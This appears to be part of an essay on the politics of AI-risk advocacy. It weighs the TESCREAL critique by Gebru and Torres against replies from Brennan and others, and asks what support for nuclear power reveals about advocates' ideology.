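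The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints will end up dropping the issue of extinction. He thinks the demands most likely to attract a crowd, including data-center moratoriums, often make poor policy. He sees the credibility of the movement's experts and the public's vague support for regulation as its best assets, and thinks a badly run popular campaign could damage both. Sherman's career illustrates the danger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

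AI safety researchers disagreed about public campaigning before the data-center protests began. *Big Picture AI Safety* collects interviews with 17 experts from 2023 and early 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, some said it was too insular, while others said it had put people off with extreme views or had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. Nobody from MIRI, the organization that has argued hardest for stopping AI, took part.

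### Who rejects technology in general

James Pethokoukis, a writer who campaigns for faster growth, thinks opposition to AI is part of a broader hostility to progress. In *The axis of US decline*, he argues that the same activists now oppose AI, data centers and nuclear power, and that some of them see data centers as a new way to attack reactors. The Sierra Club, the country's largest environmental organization, says it "remains unequivocally opposed to nuclear energy", and its page on data centers consists almost entirely of concerns about them.

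His evidence fits some of the large environmental groups, though the Sierra Club didn't sign the letter from more than 200 organizations. It fits the rest of the coalition much less well. Someone in Sarasota County who objects to a data center's effect on the electricity bill might welcome a nuclear plant that lowered it. Accelerationists who assume that people feel the same way about all technology may count such a person as an enemy of progress and never ask about reactors.

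The alliance could still block some of the reactors that pro-technology advocates want, because AI companies have become important customers for nuclear power. Microsoft's demand for electricity is funding the restart of an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Meta has agreed to a 1.2-gigawatt deal with the reactor company Oklo, and Amazon has ordered 5 gigawatts from X-energy, according to Pethokoukis. Data centers used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 12 per cent by 2028.

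So far, the best-known pro-technology advocates have mostly kept to their narrower target. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict training and chips, and Wiener opposed a moratorium. McCoy and Sherman are more willing to use the anger over data centers, but they can want allies without sharing their views of technology. They would depart more clearly from the target if they campaigned for a moratorium that did little to prevent superintelligence.

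The coalition's members would also react differently if somebody proved that superintelligence was impossible. Greenpeace would still object to the electricity and water that data centers use, and the professors would still object to their universities' contracts, but Elmore would lose her main reason for wanting a pause.

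## Does this outlook show a shared ideology?

Greenpeace and Joe Allen want to restrict AI without hoping for a posthuman future, so the charge of a shared ideology can't apply to everyone who opposes AI companies. Gebru and Torres direct the charge mainly at the people who first warned that AI could cause extinction, the movements those people founded and the donors who fund those movements. The charge is much harder to dismiss for this group, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the advocates' own writing.

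### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres set out their argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organizations, and histories of eugenics, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanism came out of the eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
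2. The other six outlooks in the acronym grew out of transhumanism or out of each other, and many of the same people helped to build several of them.
3. The seven outlooks share a hope of technological paradise and a fear of apocalypse, and they keep the eugenicists' preoccupation with intelligence.
4. People with these views founded and funded companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as well as organizations that warn about it.
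5. AGI has no defined purpose, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe.

They conclude that the promise of utopia and the warning of extinction belong to the same project. They argue that this project already harms workers, users and the environment, and that researchers should abandon it and build systems with well-defined uses.

Good evidence supports the fourth premise. Jaan Tallinn invested early in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. But you can learn very little about what someone wants governments to do from their place on Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy supporters. The list includes Moskovitz, whose money pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work; Buterin, who wants to be able to shut down most of the world's AI chips; and Andreessen, who considers existential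 risk an enemy idea.

Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of existential risk helps AI companies, because a company can present itself as a guardian of humanity while selling unsafe products. This suspicion is reasonable for a company that both warns about frontier AI and builds it, but much less so for MIRI, which wants to make the companies' main product illegal.

Their fifth premise is surprisingly close to MIRI's position. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Yudkowsky and Soares share this worry about superintelligence, and MIRI would also permit narrow systems. The two pairs disagree about which harms matter most, but either argument would give a government a reason to stop the race to build AGI.

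### A family dispute

In the essay on effective accelerationism, Torres imagines a five-foot-wide map of ideologies on which effective altruism and accelerationism are about an inch apart. AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased algorithms and worker exploitation, is about three feet away. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, cites Torres's view that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

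Torres grants that the camps disagree about danger and regulation, and that Verdon wants to maximize energy use while longtermists want to maximize value, such as happy lives. But Torres calls the quarrel a "family dispute" because both goals lead to an enormous population spread across many galaxies. Verdon himself has said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

Both sides also like the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. A type 1 civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, type 2 that of its star, and type 3 that of its galaxy. Toby Ord suggests adding a fourth type for the reachable universe. According to Truthdig, he puts humanity's present consumption at about 12 trillion watts and the fourth type's at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

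Two passages about human nature that Torres quotes are more telling. Ord writes that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a world where ordinary humans lived happily for another billion years could count as a disaster. So when Bostrom says he wants to reduce existential risk, he may also mean protecting the possibility of a posthuman future, while a legislator who repeats the phrase may only mean keeping people from dying.

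Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He treats Yudkowsky, the longtermists, Andreessen, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as believers in salvation through technology. He argues that this belief reduces complicated social problems to technical ones, makes the growth of technology companies look like a moral duty and promises an escape from every limit, including death. Becker examines more closely than Torres whether the promised future is possible, and he thinks most of it isn't.

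If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, Ord's figures imply that humanity would go from 12 trillion watts to the fourth type's total in about 3,900 years. Even light would have crossed only a small part of our own galaxy in that time, so growth has to slow long before then. But 2 per cent growth for the next 50 years would make the economy only about 2.7 times as large, and someone can want that without having a view on whether humanity could settle other galaxies. Becker also dismisses the danger from superintelligence, which needs a separate argument, because an AI could kill everyone even if nobody could ever live on Mars.

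### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) fits Torres's charge best. Bostrom calculates how many people could live in our part of the universe if a technologically advanced civilization settled it, either as biological humans or as minds running on computers. By his figures, every second of delay loses trillions of potential lives. This looks like an accelerationist argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

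Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. If the galaxies remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the future, and so would an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to lower the risk by one point. A 30-year pause would lose only about three millionths of 1 per cent of the future, so even a tiny gain in safety would justify it if the pause didn't create risks of its own.

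Bostrom ranks safety above speed because he puts so much value on a vast technological civilization, and Torres attributes the same argument to the advocates. Yudkowsky has reasoned similarly. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to reproduce and feed themselves, since "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres's main essay on the subject, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, quotes this reply, which is hard to read as concern only for people alive today.

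However, Bostrom addressed his conclusion to utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being. He noted that people who care only about those already alive should also worry about speed, because many people alive today would die before a delayed technology arrived. His case for waiting ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point therefore depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Someone who doesn't count them can still support a pause if the risk to living people is large, as Jones's calculations imply.

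This difference could in principle help identify who holds which view, but Alexander, Buterin, and Scher and colleagues all discuss pauses of years or decades, not millions of years. A longtermist and a parent worried about their children could both favour a 20-year pause.

### The replies

In an essay on what they call the "TESCREAL" bungle, Ozy Brennan concedes that Torres's acronym can help outsiders see what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common. Brennan compares the two to a Democrat and a Republican. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and a name for those shared beliefs would be useful. But the comparison also shows the acronym's limits, since few Americans would agree that an election doesn't matter because both candidates believe in liberal democracy.

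Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses people's beliefs with the assumptions behind the conversations they take part in. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism, even if transhumanists started the conversation.

Torres has partly accepted this point, but not always consistently. The main essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven outlooks, and later as anyone with links to more than one. The second definition would include someone who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong for advice on clear thinking. It might also have included Torres, who took part in these movements for about a decade. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Torres says that many effective altruists think longtermism is "nuts".

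Torres answers that the most influential people in these movements often hold the most radical views. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres similarly argue that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even though many people working on it don't share them. This is a good answer to the question of who set the movements' direction, but it doesn't help establish what any particular advocate believes.

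Torres also worries that people who expect paradise will do anything to protect it. The worry has some basis, because someone who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally could use it to justify terrible crimes. Bostrom has suggested giving a 1 per cent chance to a future with 10⁵² lives. On those figures, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives on average, far more than have ever existed.

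Brennan replies that philosophers generally treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it reaches a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that it's difficult to say exactly where to stop. A better reply is that the advocates don't rely on minuscule probabilities. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a few decades, the danger to the eight billion people now alive is reason enough to act.

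Another dispute is over religion. Torres describes transhumanism as a substitute for Christianity, in which people build heaven themselves, cryonics offers resurrection and AGI takes the place of God. Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving the world, as the signers of the Humanist Manifesto did in 1933. The resemblance to religion may explain why the ideas attract people, but it isn't evidence of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

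The political left disagrees about the charge too. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) presents the charge to British socialists, with Torres as a guide. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked it in an article whose title mentions conspiracy theories and "left futurism". In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discuss what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what could replace it.

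Some people hope for a technologically transformed humanity and also oppose capitalism, which is hard to reconcile with Torres's description of both longtermism and e/acc as libertarian and strongly capitalist. If people can hold both views, hoping for such a transformation doesn't commit them to deregulation, and supporting deregulation is weak evidence that someone has that hope.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Gebru and Torres's own method against them. It traces their language about utopia and apocalypse to twentieth-century arguments over determinism and Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age. Even if this history is right, it doesn't make Gebru and Torres wrong about AI companies, just as the link between transhumanism and eugenics doesn't make Yudkowsky wrong about superintelligence.

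### Origins, hopes and policies

The charge that these movements share an ideology combines three claims: that the movements have common intellectual origins, that their members have the same ultimate hopes, and that they want the same policies. Each claim needs different evidence.

The evidence for common origins is strong. In the 1990s, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, who later popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", took part in a mailing list run by the Extropians, the first organized transhumanists. Yudkowsky later founded an annual Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Old emails, conference programs and grant records can establish such connections but not what someone wants today, as Torres's own departure from longtermism shows.

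People also don't always get their hopes from an ideology. Torres suggests that Musk already wanted to colonize space and then found a moral justification for it in longtermism. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* goes further and calls effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's "same old impulses". If that's right, critics of a company would learn more from its financial accounts than from what its founder reads. The explanation works less well for Yudkowsky, who abandoned the project he had founded an institute to pursue.

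Evidence of people's hopes comes from what they say they want and what they do about it. This evidence is plentiful for Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky but much weaker for their followers, since only about a quarter of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 wanted longtermist causes to be the movement's main focus. Even people close to transhumanism wonder how many hold the whole set of beliefs. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius mainly asks Torres how real all of it is, and says "are you for real?" has always been his reaction to people who take such ideas too seriously.

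A researcher could ask advocates whether they would accept a permanent ban on superintelligence if humanity could flourish indefinitely in its present form. Bostrom's and Ord's writings suggest that they would see such a ban as an enormous loss, whereas someone who only wants people to survive should be content with it.

Bills, votes and public proposals provide the evidence about policy. They show that shared hopes don't produce shared policies, and that people with opposite hopes can agree on a policy:

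| | Connection to the seven movements | Hopes for a posthuman future? | Position on frontier AI | Wants more growth or building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Founded one of them | Yes | Global ban | Yes |
| Verdon | Borrows from several | Yes | Build it as fast as possible | Yes |
| Torres | Former longtermist | No | Moratorium | No |
| Wiener | Some allies have connections | Has not said so | Safety duties and a federal regulator | Yes, especially housing |

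Torres wants strict limits on AI but doesn't share the wider optimism about technology and growth. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and has called for an end to economic growth. Brennan also quotes a passage in which Torres wants society "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan objects that this would lead to the deaths of premature babies and disabled people who depend on technology, but allows that Torres may have put the point more strongly than intended.

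Verdon and Andreessen are optimists who dismiss the risk from AI. Verdon shares Yudkowsky's hope of spreading intelligence through the universe but sees no reason to wait. Torres jokes that the two camps would be happily united if they could get over their disagreement about the danger.

Whether that makes it a family dispute depends on what you fear. Torres is more worried about the future that both camps want, and someone who considers that future a catastrophe may not care much which camp brings it about. For anyone who mainly wants to avoid being killed by an AI, the difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon matters more than everything they share.

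### What support for reactors adds

Support for nuclear power, housing and medicine shows which policies people favor. Critics who say it reveals a shared transhumanist ideology are inferring people's hopes from their policy views. The support is evidence for that only to the extent that it is more common among transhumanists than among everyone else.

Suppose that 10 per cent of adults are transhumanists, and that 90 per cent of transhumanists and 59 per cent of other adults want more reactors. The 59 per cent is the share Pew found among American adults in general. In a group of 1,000 adults, 90 transhumanists and 531 others would want more reactors. Learning only that someone wanted more reactors would raise the chance that this person was a transhumanist from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

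Support for cryonics would be much stronger evidence of transhumanism. If 30 per cent of transhumanists and 1 per cent of other people wanted it, the same group would contain 30 transhumanists and 9 others who did, and the chance that a supporter was a transhumanist would rise to 77 per cent. These shares are invented, apart from the Pew figure, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares support both cryonics and reactors, and anyone who already knows they support cryonics learns almost nothing more about their hopes from their support for reactors.

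If AI risk advocates support nuclear power, finding that they also support more housing and faster drug approval adds little evidence of a shared ideology. People who support one of these policies often support the others for ordinary reasons, such as lower rents and better health, so the three opinions aren't independent evidence.

Torres could reply that the revealing fact is the combination of enthusiasm for most technology and fear of AI. Quoting Bensinger's joke about the word "doomer" is meant to show this combination, though the joke described someone with several exceptions to their enthusiasm for technology.

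Supporting technology while fearing superintelligence is weaker evidence of a shared ideology than it used to be. In 2005, almost nobody had heard that AI might cause extinction unless they read Bostrom, Yudkowsky or other writers close to transhumanism. Someone who loved technology and feared superintelligence had probably learned the fear from these writers and may well have shared their hopes. By 2026, a voter who already wanted cheaper apartments and electricity could hear the same warning from Bernie Sanders or a Christian podcaster.

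Asking people why they support reactors would be more useful. Verdon wants civilization to use more energy because he thinks that is the purpose of life. Alexander wants nuclear power because coal smoke kills people. Both would support the same power plant, but only Verdon's reason is evidence of the ideology Torres describes.
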